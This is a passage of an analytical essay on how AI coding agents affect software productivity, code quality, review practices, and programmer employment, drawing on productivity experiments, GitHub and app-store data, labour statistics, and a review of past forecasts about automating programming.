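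People also use screens to look at information, not only to enter it. A designer has to see the bathroom to know whether she likes it, and a manager who approves unusual orders needs to see what makes them unusual. If typing disappears from office work, data-entry forms will probably go first. Screens for comparing, checking and approving could become more important, because people who no longer enter the orders themselves have no other way to know what is in them.

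## Whether faster coding has produced more finished software

Coding agents can write a change to a program in minutes, but how much sooner the program is finished depends on how much of the work is coding. For their 2019 study, *Today was a Good Day*, Meyer, Barr and colleagues analysed 5,971 responses from developers at Microsoft and found that they spent little of their time on development. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) point out in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* that coding took between 9% and 61% of developers' time in the earlier research that the 2019 study summarised.

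The range is wide partly because researchers define coding differently. In *Time Warp* (2025), another survey at Microsoft, developers spent about 11% of the week on coding, 12% on meetings and other communication, 9% on debugging and 5% on reviewing code. But a survey by the software company JetBrains put coding at more than 60%, because it included debugging and tidying up existing code, according to *Knowledge Activation* (2026).

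If coding is 30% of the work, making it instant speeds up the whole job by a factor of at most 1/0.7, or 1.43, according to the formula from the discussion of Brooks. The limit is 2.5 if coding is 60% of the work and 1.12 if it is 11%.

These limits assume that tasks other than coding take as long as before. But AI also helps people find bugs, write tests and understand unfamiliar code. If coding is 30% of the work and becomes instant, and the other tasks take 20% less time, the whole job goes 1.79 times as fast, instead of 1.43. But people also have to instruct the AI and check what it produces. If that adds a tenth of the original total time and the other tasks take as long as before, the speedup falls to 1.25. Researchers have to measure which effect is larger, because the formula can't determine it.

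### METR's experiments with experienced developers

In early controlled experiments, developers with AI finished small, isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster. In 2025 METR tested AI on ordinary work. Sixteen experienced developers from major open-source projects chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, mostly jobs of an hour or two. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. If the developers had decided, they might have used AI mainly on the tasks that suited it.

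The tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 40%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. This is a good reason to distrust surveys in which developers estimate how much time AI saves them.

The developers knew their projects well and used tools from the first half of 2025, so the result is weak evidence about today's agents. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with more developers and newer tools. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had also taken part in the first experiment, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

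Both intervals include zero, but the true savings could be larger because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI and stayed out of the experiment or held back tasks. Suppose AI saves a developer 80% of the time on two of ten equally long tasks and 5% on the rest. The average saving is 20%, but if she holds back those two tasks, the measured saving is only 5%. METR concluded that AI had probably made developers faster by then, but its *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the data an unreliable signal of how much faster.

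### A company that set out to double its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09.

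He and colleagues estimated how much of this was due to AI by comparing each developer's output before and after she started using it, adjusting for changes in her coworkers' output in the same months. For example, if her pull requests rise by 30% while those of coworkers whose AI use hasn't changed rise by 15%, the estimated effect is a 13% increase (1.30/1.15 = 1.13). On average, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and increased further with use, reaching 46% above the earlier level.

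The rest of the increase came in early 2026 and reached all developers at once. AI could have caused some of it, for instance through automatic reviewers that handled everyone's changes. He and colleagues therefore put AI's effect between about 1.5 and 2.09. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because developers chose when and how much to use AI, and two stricter methods gave smaller estimates of the average effect. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, though this difference could be due to chance.

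The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers who had to double their pull requests don't seem to have simply split their work into smaller pieces. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The company's spending on Claude Code, one of its main AI tools, reached $856 per developer in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones didn't rise. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the measure doesn't capture faults nobody has noticed or code that will be hard to change later. Bug fixes per developer grew even faster than new features, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new code.

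Pull requests also aren't finished products, and the study didn't measure whether customers received twice as many improvements or wanted the ones they received.

### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured output closer to the finished product. It studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched those who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The tools were of three kinds: autocomplete, like the first Copilot; agents that a developer supervises as they work; and autonomous agents that are given a task and return a pull request.

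The table shows the average increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a set of changes that a developer saves with a short description, and a release is a numbered version packaged for users.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
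| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not estimated | 30% |

Summaries of the paper often mix figures for different sets of tools. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a 30% rise in releases, which is for all three tools together, with an eightfold rise in lines of code, which is for supervised agents alone. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, while lines of code rose about seventeenfold for all three tools together. MIT Sloan correctly compares the 30% with a 180% rise in commits, since both figures are for all three tools.

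The last column adds up effects from different groups of developers. The autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, and the other figures come from people who adopted agents in 2025. Demirer and colleagues didn't follow anyone through all three stages. They also assumed that autonomous agents have no effect on releases, because these agents can't publish a release themselves. But an agent that finishes a feature could help a person publish the next version sooner, so the 30% may be too low.

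The figures for lines of code need even more caution, because they are averages of individual percentage changes. If one developer goes from 100 lines a week to 5,000 and six others don't change, the average increase is 700%. The percentage gains were also largest for people who had done little before. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

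Software releases rose by 29% among developers who adopted Claude Code, but hardly at all among those who adopted either of two other agents. The difference may be because the Claude Code users were more skilled to begin with or used the tool for different work.

### More apps, but no more use of them

Activity on GitHub doesn't show whether new programs reach users or how much people use them, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at four online stores. New apps in Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. In Google's store, the monthly number had declined for years but rose from about 42,000 in January 2025 to 60,000. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000, although this growth began before agents were common. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

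Total use of new programs did not rise. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new programs received in their first three months. In the three stores with usage data, these totals stayed flat or fell. In Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

The researchers go a little too far in concluding that the additional apps have brought users little benefit, even by suiting some of them better than existing apps. If the number of new apps doubles while the share that gets at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number that do still rises by a third. The study also leaves out private programs, such as one a shop owner writes for her own tills, and software that companies write for internal use. Much of the benefit might be in these programs, which may be very useful without ever getting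 ten ratings.

### The quality of code that agents write

Developers throw away much of the code that agents write. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. Only 59% of the agents' code ended up in the developers' commits. Narayanan and Kapoor quote 44% from the same project, which is still adding sessions. Discarded code can still be useful, because a bad version can help a developer decide what she wants.

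Code that survives may be harder to maintain. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, compared 518 open-source projects that had adopted agents with similar projects that hadn't. After adoption, warnings from a program that checks code for likely faults rose by about 18%. A measure of how hard the code is to follow, based on features such as conditions nested inside other conditions, rose by about 39%. Some of the difference appeared before adoption, so agents may not have caused all of it. Commits rose by 36% in projects where agents were the first visible AI tool. In projects that had already used AI in their code editors, commits rose by only 3%, but the code still became more complex.

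Other evidence is more favourable. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people, all in popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as the human ones to introduce bugs, or less likely. But developers mostly gave the agents repetitive, clearly defined tasks, and the sample contains only changes the projects had accepted.

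Unreviewed code is probably worse than reviewed code. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish "vibe coding", in which a person tells an agent what to do and doesn't review the code, from "agentic engineering", in which an engineer supervises the agent and remains responsible for the result. They cite SWE-chat, by Baumann and colleagues, which found that vibe-coded commits introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of commits written only by people. But SWE-chat counted a session as vibe coding if the agent wrote virtually all the code, as it did in 41% of sessions. That definition includes sessions in which an engineer reviewed every line but typed none. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of supervision, and people may also supervise less when they are building something that doesn't need to be secure.

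People seem to be reviewing code less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public projects of 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on pull requests that used AI as they had on pull requests in early 2024, and 46% as many on pull requests with no trace of AI. If AI makes code wordier, comments per line would fall even if reviewers were just as careful. But at the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from 39% to 21%.

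Open-source projects can give the least review to the changes that need it most. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when people used AI to contribute to these projects, those with little previous involvement in the code got their changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members.

### Why releases have risen less than code

A popular explanation for why releases haven't kept pace with code is that people can't review the code fast enough. At the company that set out to double its pull requests, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than comparable ones to get from the first human review to merging. Some open-source projects also report that poor AI-written submissions take up their main developers' time, according to Scientific American.

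Review can't explain most of the gap on GitHub, though. Demirer and colleagues counted only the lines and commits on each project's main branch, the shared version of the code, so those changes had already passed any review the project required. Testing could still delay releases. A company could check this by giving randomly chosen teams more time for review and testing and seeing whether they release more than other teams.

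Narayanan and Kapoor explain the gap more broadly. They argue that AI has sped up the middle of the work, but people still have to decide what to build and take responsibility for what they deliver. Both tasks require a deep understanding of the program and the business.

Demirer and colleagues express a similar idea in a mathematical model, in which the output of each stage depends on the output of the stage before it and on human effort. Suppose the earlier stage grows by a factor *A* while human effort at the next stage stays the same. With the values that best fit the autocomplete data, the next stage grows by a factor of

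1 / (0.75/*A*³ + 0.25)^(1/3)

Even if *A* is infinite, this is only about 1.59. There are five such steps between lines of code and releases, and applying the formula five times gives a factor of about 1.09. Under these assumptions, unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%.

Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, which exceeds the model's 9% limit for a tool that only writes code. Demirer and colleagues think this is because agents also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. The limit therefore applies only to faster coding, and it should rise as agents take over more of the other work. The model's good fit to the data doesn't show that human effort is the bottleneck, because the model assumes it is. If the bottleneck is coordination between people, the gap should be much smaller in projects with only one developer.

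Some of the gap may come from agents writing longer code rather than from a bottleneck. With supervised agents, lines of code grew by a factor of 8.4, while commits grew by a factor of 2.1. If an agent uses 40 lines for a discount rule that a programmer would have written in ten, the line count quadruples but the software does the same thing. Comparing the 65% rise in pull requests with the 20% rise in releases is more informative, because longer code doesn't directly increase the number of pull requests. The extra pull requests could also be of little value. Counting how many user requests a team resolves, and how many people use the resulting features, would help show whether they are.

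Release counts are an imperfect measure too. A firm that publishes a new version every month will publish 12 a year whether each contains three improvements or nine. Many websites change several times a day without numbered releases. Researchers could compare what successive releases contain instead of only counting them.

It may also be too early to tell. Demirer and colleagues measured releases about half a year after adoption, and the increase built up gradually over that time. If delay is the main reason for the gap, releases by the same developers should catch up with their pull requests over the next year or two. If people are the bottleneck, the gap should last until they reorganise their work or agents take over more of it. Companies can also shorten the wait by accepting less human review, as the one with the doubling target did. Researchers would then also have to track faults and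 repairs, because repairs can take more time than the earlier release saved.

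## Programmers' jobs and the demand for software

At the imaginary software firm, AI cut the time needed for each change from 20 hours to 15. That made two or three of the ten jobs unnecessary, unless cheaper changes brought in more orders. A simple model shows how much of the lost work extra orders can replace.

### When cheaper software creates jobs

Let *a* be the cost of human labour in one unit of software and *c* all other costs, such as computing, so that the price is *a* + *c*. Suppose that the amount customers buy is proportional to (*a* + *c*)^(−*e*). The number *e* is the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales grow when the price falls by 1%. Employment is the labour per unit multiplied by the number of units, so it is proportional to

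*a*(*a* + *c*)^(−*e*)

The table uses invented values, with *c* = 0.1, and sets sales and employment at *a* = 1 to 1.

| Labour cost per unit (*a*) | Software sold if *e* = 1.5 | Employment if *e* = 1.5 | Employment if *e* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.24 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 7.0 | 1.40 | 0.57 |
| 0.05 | 19.9 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 31.6 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

If *e* is 0.8, sales grow too little to replace the work saved, so every reduction in labour reduces employment. If *e* is 1.5, employment first rises and then falls, because the other costs don't shrink with labour. When labour makes up 80% of the price, cutting labour by 1% lowers the price by 0.8% and raises sales by 1.2%, which more than replaces the work saved. At *a* = 0.2, labour is two thirds of the price and the two effects cancel out. When *a* is below 0.2, each further saving reduces employment. In general,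 employment rises only while labour's share of the price is greater than 1/*e*.

Near-complete automation at the software firm meant half an hour of human work per change, or *a* = 0.025. The firm would then sell 26 times as many changes but need only six or seven people instead of ten. Cheaper software can therefore create jobs when automation is partial and destroy them when it is nearly complete, even if customers respond to prices in the same way.

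The model assumes that competition passes all savings on to customers, that wages stay the same and that *e* is the same at every price. It also keeps *c* fixed. If computing became much cheaper too, employment would rise for longer, and with no other costs it would never start to fall. If agents need more computing as they take over more work, employment starts to fall sooner.

The size of *e* is uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is high, because the amount of software has grown a millionfold and the profession has grown with it. But computers also became far cheaper, so we can't tell from this history how buyers respond to the price of software alone. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, expect rising demand to matter more in the long run, since businesses need time to develop new products.

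Crane and Soto, economists at the US Federal Reserve, also give the example of bank tellers, whose number stayed about level from 1980 even though cash machines took over much of their work. Banks opened more branches because branches had become cheaper to run and regulation had changed. If tellers had kept their share of jobs in banking, their number would have grown greatly.

### Employment since 2022

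Crane and Soto made a similar comparison for "coders", their term for people in occupations that rely heavily on programming. Coders hold about 3.7% of US jobs. Their number grew by 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and by about 1% a year afterwards.

Some of this slowdown could have come from the industries that employ coders. If an industry grows by 5% and nothing has changed for coders in particular, the number of coders in it should also grow by about 5%. Crane and Soto used this assumption to estimate how fast the number of coders would have grown, and found that actual growth since ChatGPT's release was about 3 percentage points a year lower. Over three years, that adds up to roughly 500,000 jobs. They don't conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs, partly because many of these people would have found work in other occupations.

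They also caution that AI may not account for all of the 3 points. Interest rates rose in 2022, and people spent less online as the pandemic eased. The comparison should allow for such changes if they affected whole industries, but not if they affected coders more than their colleagues. From 2022, for example, US companies had to spread the tax deduction for software development over several years. The slowdown also appeared in industries with few coders, where the tax change should have mattered less.

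The timing is ambiguous. The gap widened mainly in mid-2024, which would fit a gradual response to better models, but a statistical test places a break in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. When Crane and Soto made the group of occupations about a quarter larger or smaller, nearly all the estimates stayed negative, but about half were no longer statistically significant. They found no break in coders' average pay.

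Official statistics also show slow growth. The United States had 1,717,800 software developers in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, which is 24,000 (1.4%) more than the 2024 figure in O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*. Lemire (2026) points out in *The data does not show mass unemployment* that developers also made up a larger share of the population in 2025 than in 2021.

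The Bureau still expects the number of developers to grow faster than employment as a whole, but it has lowered its forecast. It projected growth of 17.9% for 2023 to 2033, 16% for 2024 to 2034, and 10% for 2025 to 2035. For testers, the forecast fell from 11.8% in the first of these projections to 6% in the latest.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts "computer programmers" separately from software developers and describes their job as turning developers' designs into code. There were only 121,200 of them in 2024, and the Bureau's *Computer Programmers* projects a 6% decline by 2034, partly because of automation. Their median pay in May 2025 was $100,390, compared with $135,980 for developers. This fits the idea that coding alone is losing value, but the two occupations overlap. Crane and Soto found from workers' descriptions of their duties that developers also write a lot of code, so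 some of the decline in programmers may be a change of job title.

### Openings and hires

Job advertisements react faster than employment. US advertisements for software developers fell by more than half in 2022 and 2023. They rose by almost 15% between February 2025 and July 2026, while advertisements for all jobs fell by 7%, according to figures from the job site Indeed in 中财网's *AI工具后软件开发岗位反弹 招聘增近15%* (2026). Developer advertisements were still about 27.5% below their level before the pandemic. The recovery began around the time coding agents appeared. Demand therefore didn't collapse immediately, but the timing doesn't show that agents caused the recovery.

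By autumn 2026, job openings for engineers at technology companies had almost stopped growing. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) used data on more than 9,000 of these companies worldwide. Openings grew by 29% in 2024 and 15% in 2025, but by only 2.5% in the year to November 2026, when there were fewer than in March.

Actual hiring looks worse. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, less than half the 2022 peak of 239,000. Openings have risen by 44% since January 2024 while hires have fallen by 17%, and Rachitsky takes this as a sign that good engineers have become harder to find. But the data on openings is worldwide while the data on hires covers only the US, and companies may also advertise jobs they are in no hurry to fill.

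Hiring of engineers can halve while the number employed slowly rises. An engineer who changes companies counts as a hire but doesn't add to the number of engineers. If people stay in their jobs because the market is uncertain, companies have fewer leavers to replace and so hire less.

Product managers, who decide what a product should do, have fared better. In November 2026 there were more openings for them than at any time in nearly four years, and their share of hires in five core technology roles had risen from 16% in 2021 to 21%. One would expect this if coding now takes less work but deciding what to build takes as much as before, though other changes in the industry could also explain it.

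### Layoffs attributed to AI

In February 2026 the payments company Block announced it would lay off 4,000 people, and its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI made smaller teams possible. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. A data scientist who resigned said she had seen very limited productivity gains from AI.

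Snap, the maker of Snapchat, laid off about 1,000 people in April. Its chief executive mainly cited AI, but an activist investor had been demanding cost cuts, and 150 of the jobs were in a single division, augmented reality. The financial software company Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May. The press linked the cuts to AI, but Intuit's chief executive said "none of it had to do with AI".

Companies have a reason to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. In one survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59% of US hiring managers admitted emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes, because it sounds better than financial trouble. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies to tick a box on their notices of mass layoffs if AI was a cause. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers.

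That figure is probably too low. A company may tell investors that it is replacing staff with AI but avoid telling the state. AI can also contribute to layoffs that have other causes, since a company that has to save money may cut more jobs if it expects AI to help the remaining staff cope.

Some layoffs also result from what managers expect AI to do. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large staff reductions in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had done so because of AI they had already introduced. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a sign that executives believe misleading stories about AI. A company that finds it has cut too many jobs may hire again.

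Slower hiring is a better sign of AI's effect on employment than layoffs are. Layoffs require severance pay, damage morale, and remove people who know the company's programs. A company that needs fewer programmers can usually wait for some to leave and not replace them. If 10% leave each year, a team of 100 shrinks to 81 in two years without any layoffs.

Hiring data don't show why a company has stopped hiring. Crane and Soto note that a company may freeze hiring because it expects AI to do more of the work soon, before its productivity has improved.

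### Fewer openings for beginners

In January 2026 the Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, found that employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI was lower mainly because fewer people were entering those occupations, not because more were leaving. Among young people entering the labour market, the share who immediately found work in the most exposed occupations had fallen by more than 3 percentage points since November 2023. The share who found work in the least exposed occupations had held steady, so a general shortage of jobs for young people is unlikely to explain the fall.

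Crane and Soto cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues with a similar result. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the half of occupations more exposed to AI fell by about 12% relative to the least exposed quarter. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports a drop of about 20% for young software developers. It also reports that senior and AI-related jobs led the recovery in job advertisements.

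Osmani (2026), in *The Next Two Years of Software Engineering*, reports another study, which used data on 62 million workers to compare companies that had adopted generative AI with others. Junior employment at the adopters fell by 9 to 10% within six quarters, while senior employment hardly changed. The study covers all junior workers, not only developers. Early adopters may also have differed from the other companies in other ways, such as by having hired too many people during the pandemic.

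Beginners are probably easier to replace because employers give them small, clearly described tasks, such as fixing a known bug, which AI agents do best. Experienced developers can break up a vague request and notice when an agent has made a mistake. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do* that job advertisements for beginners fell by 27% in four years while senior developers' pay jumped. The period begins soon after the hiring boom of 2022, so AI may not explain the whole fall.

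In *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic reports that the junior share of its technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9%, and the junior share of its technical staff from 21% to 14%. But the company also tripled in size, so the number of juniors may have risen. For example, if a technical staff of 100 with 21 juniors grew to 300 with 42, the junior share would fall to 14% while the number of juniors doubled.

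Anthropic's survey of its managers is more direct evidence. In April 2026, about a third of its machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. But Anthropic sells the agents that would replace those people, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) says outside researchers questioned the motives behind the report shortly before the company's expected share listing.

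Osmani warns that an industry that stops training juniors could run short of senior engineers in five to ten years. No single company has much reason to prevent this, because a junior it trains may leave for a competitor. A shortage would raise senior pay and make training worthwhile again, unless agents could do senior work by then. Students are already responding to the weak market. In *Do programmers have a future?* (Lerner, 2026), a programming trainer describes young people who have searched for work for a year or more, and reports a steep fall in computer science enrolment.

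### Software written by people in other jobs

Lerner expects large software companies to need far fewer developers, perhaps 50 or even 10 for work that used to take 500. But he thinks the world will need more programmers overall, because organisations of every size will want custom programs and someone to direct the AI agents that write them. A shop, for example, might employ a programmer one day a week, much as it calls in an electrician.

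Crane and Soto's figures partly fit this. After ChatGPT's release, the number of coders stopped growing in industries where they make up more than a tenth of the staff, but continued to grow by about 2% a year in other industries. Once they allowed for each industry's overall growth, however, the slowdown was about as large in both groups, so outside the software business, too, the number of coders fell relative to the number of their colleagues.

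The shop owner might also manage without a programmer. According to 凤凰网's *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026), a salesperson at Anthropic who had never been able to do such work spent three or four hours using AI to build a dashboard of the data he needed. He already knew which customer information belonged together, whereas a programmer would have had to ask him.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people outside the profession will write most of the additional software. They argue that FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL all raised this hope and that it "never happened", because the hard part is making good decisions and being accountable for them rather than learning a language. They overstate the historical case, since FORTRAN and spreadsheets did let many engineers and office workers manage without a programmer. The profession grew anyway, because there was so much other software to write.

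The division of work may be similar with agents. The salesperson can check his dashboard against customers he knows, and it does little harm if it fails for a day. The shop owner has more to lose if her own discount program overcharges people or the tills stop working on a Saturday, so she has more reason to pay a professional. The amount of work left for professionals depends on how often agents get such programs right without their help.

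This shift will be hard to follow in official statistics. A salesperson who spends half his week building dashboards would still be counted as a salesperson, so the number of people who make software could rise while the official count of software developers falls.

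## How past predictions about automating software work turned out

In September 1987 the Israeli newspaper Maariv ran an article headlined "programming, a profession with no future". Ezra Ben-Kochav, a specialist it quoted, argued that new languages and program generators halved the time a project took and required much less professional knowledge. He also cited American studies in which fewer students were choosing computer science, because demand was shrinking. By 2000 the United States had about 700,000 programmers and as many software developers, according to *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"*, a collection of such forecasts.

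People have also made the opposite mistake of saying that machines couldn't do something they later did. The table covers both kinds of prediction. "Out of reach" marks things people thought machines couldn't do, and "soon" marks automation they expected too early.

| Date | Prediction | Type | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1954 | Programmers, as Backus recalls: nobody can automate efficient programming | Out of reach | None | FORTRAN did it in 1957 |
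| 1954 | IBM: FORTRAN "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging" | Soon | On release | Coding became much faster, but debugging remained |
| 1965 | Herbert Simon: machines will do "any work that a man can do" | Soon | 1985 | Missed |
| 1967 | Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer: the problems of creating AI "will be substantially solved" | Soon | "Within a generation" | Missed |
| 1981 | James Martin: *Application Development Without Programmers* | Soon | None | Office workers made their own reports, and the number of programmers grew |
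| 1981 | The creator of The Last One: "the last human-produced program that needs to be written" | Soon | None | Wrong |
| 1982 | Japan's trade ministry: computers that reason in logic and understand near-natural language | Soon | Ten years | Missed, and ordinary computers overtook its special machines |
| 1985 | Peter Naur: newcomers can't recover a team's understanding of a program from its text and documents | Out of reach | None | Partly overturned: agents repair unfamiliar programs, but maintainers rejected about half of the fixes that passed tests |
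| 1986 | Frederick Brooks: "hard even to imagine" automatic programming for ordinary software | Out of reach | None | Language models have written ordinary programs since the early 2020s |
| 1987 | Maariv: "a profession with no future" | Soon | None | The profession grew |
| 1992 | Rich and Waters: "no hint" of a system that is expert in every field | Out of reach | None | One model now writes programs for shops, banks and laboratories |
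| 1992 | Rich and Waters: conversation in English is "far beyond the current abilities" of AI | Out of reach | None | Chatbots have managed it since about 2022 |

Some of these people were less wrong than they appear in the table. Rich and Waters were describing the AI of 1992, and did so correctly. Martin promised less in his book than in its title, and spreadsheets soon let many office workers manage partly without programmers, as he expected.

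### Forgotten predictions and missing deadlines

Readers can't tell from the table how often such predictions fail, because it lists only failures. People remember a spectacular mistake longer than a forecast that came true. But IBM also promised in 1954 that FORTRAN programs would run about as fast as hand-coded ones. Backus writes that his group's promise was one "more of faith than of knowledge", but it turned out to be right. Brooks forecast in 1986 that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade, and nothing that appeared by 1996 seems to have done so.

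Predictions without deadlines distort the record further. One success refutes a claim that machines will never do a task, but no number of failures can confirm it. An undated claim that machines will do the task can be confirmed but never refuted, because a success could still come later. All five "out of reach" entries lack a deadline, so they could only turn out wrong or stay undecided.

Vague wording also makes predictions hard to judge. In his history of FORTRAN, Backus predicted that the next revolution in programming would need a far more powerful kind of language and a way to run its programs at little extra cost. He was right only if English counts as that language. AI models turn English into ordinary code that runs at the usual speed, but they write that code in the same kinds of language that programmers already used.

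Rich and Waters expected automatic programming systems to be "more like vacuum cleaners than like self-cleaning ovens". A vacuum cleaner makes its users more productive but leaves them a lot of work, whereas a self-cleaning oven needs only the push of a button. Their prediction was accurate for thirty years. An agent that works alone for hours and then needs somebody to check the result falls between the two.

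A fairer test would use forecasts that somebody wrote down in advance, with dates or probabilities, and later scored without leaving any out.

### Frey and Osborne's probabilities

In 2013 two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, published a probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. Their best-known result, which *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* (2016) quotes, was that 47% of US employment was at risk. Software work came out very unevenly:

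| Occupation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 48% |
| Software developers, systems software | 13% |
| Software developers, applications | 4.2% |
| Computer systems analysts | 0.65% |

To get these numbers for *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They asked whether people could specify all the tasks of a job well enough for state-of-the-art equipment to perform them, given plenty of data. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about, which included none of the four in the table.

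They then took nine scores for every occupation from a US government database. Three concern dexterity and cramped workplaces, two concern originality and the fine arts, and four concern dealing with people, such as negotiation and persuasion. A statistical model learned from the 70 labelled occupations how these scores relate to the labels. It gives each occupation a number *f* and turns it into a probability:

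probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

*f* is about −0.1 for programmers and about −3.1 for application developers. The 48% is therefore the model's estimate of the chance that the researchers would have labelled programming as automatable. It isn't the share of a programmer's tasks that a machine could do, or the chance that the job will disappear by some date.

None of the nine scores measures how hard it is for a machine to write code. Developers presumably had a lower estimated risk of automation because the database rates their work as more original or more social.

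The American Action Forum, a US policy institute, points out that the model's results contradict some of Frey and Osborne's own labels. They had labelled restaurant servers as not automatable and surveyors as automatable, but the model gave servers a 94% chance of automation and surveyors 38%. Frey and Osborne intended the scores to correct mistakes in the labels. But the labelled occupations were the ones they were surest about, so the disagreements could equally mean that nine scores leave out too much about each occupation.

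Frey and Osborne thought that creative and social jobs were unlikely to be automated over "the next decade or two", a period ending between 2023 and 2033. Employment has so far followed their ranking, which put programmers at greater risk than developers. In the US household survey, the number of full-time computer programmers fell from about 700,000 in 2000 to 425,000 in 2019, while the number of developers rose to 1.71 million. These changes came before language models could write useful programs, so they don't confirm the reasoning behind the ranking. The models now write code for developers as easily as for programmers.

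Later studies mostly measured "exposure" to AI instead. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time needed to do it at the same quality. By this measure, jobs that rely on programming were among the more exposed. This result isn't directly comparable with the one from ten years earlier, which placed developers among the safer occupations, because the two studies measured different things. A job can be fully exposed even if a machine can't do it alone, since a person may still have to do each task in half the time.

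### Surveys of AI researchers

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in the spring of 2016. They asked 36 of them when AI would be able to write "concise, efficient, human-readable Python code" for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard sorting method. The system would receive only a definition of a sorted list and examples of lists being sorted. The combined forecast gave this an even chance within 8.2 years, or by the summer of 2024. Individual researchers disagreed widely, and the even-odds estimates of four respondents listed in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) ranged from 7 to 20 years.

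Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, checked all 32 tasks in the 2016 survey and judged that AI could do the Python task by February 2023. This is right if only the result counts. But language models are trained on many copies of quicksort, which gave them much more information than the definition and examples specified in the task.

Levermore scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Perfect forecasts score 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. For the Python task, he used the median answers to one version of the question, which were a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10. For dates between two such points he used the lower probability, so he counted this as a 10% forecast. The event happened, so the forecast scored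 (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81.

The researchers scored 0.21 across all 32 tasks. Levermore estimates that they had expected about nine tasks to become possible, and ten did. If they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, they would have scored 0.27. He concludes that they did fairly well, although AI progressed faster than they expected in coding and more slowly in robotics and games.
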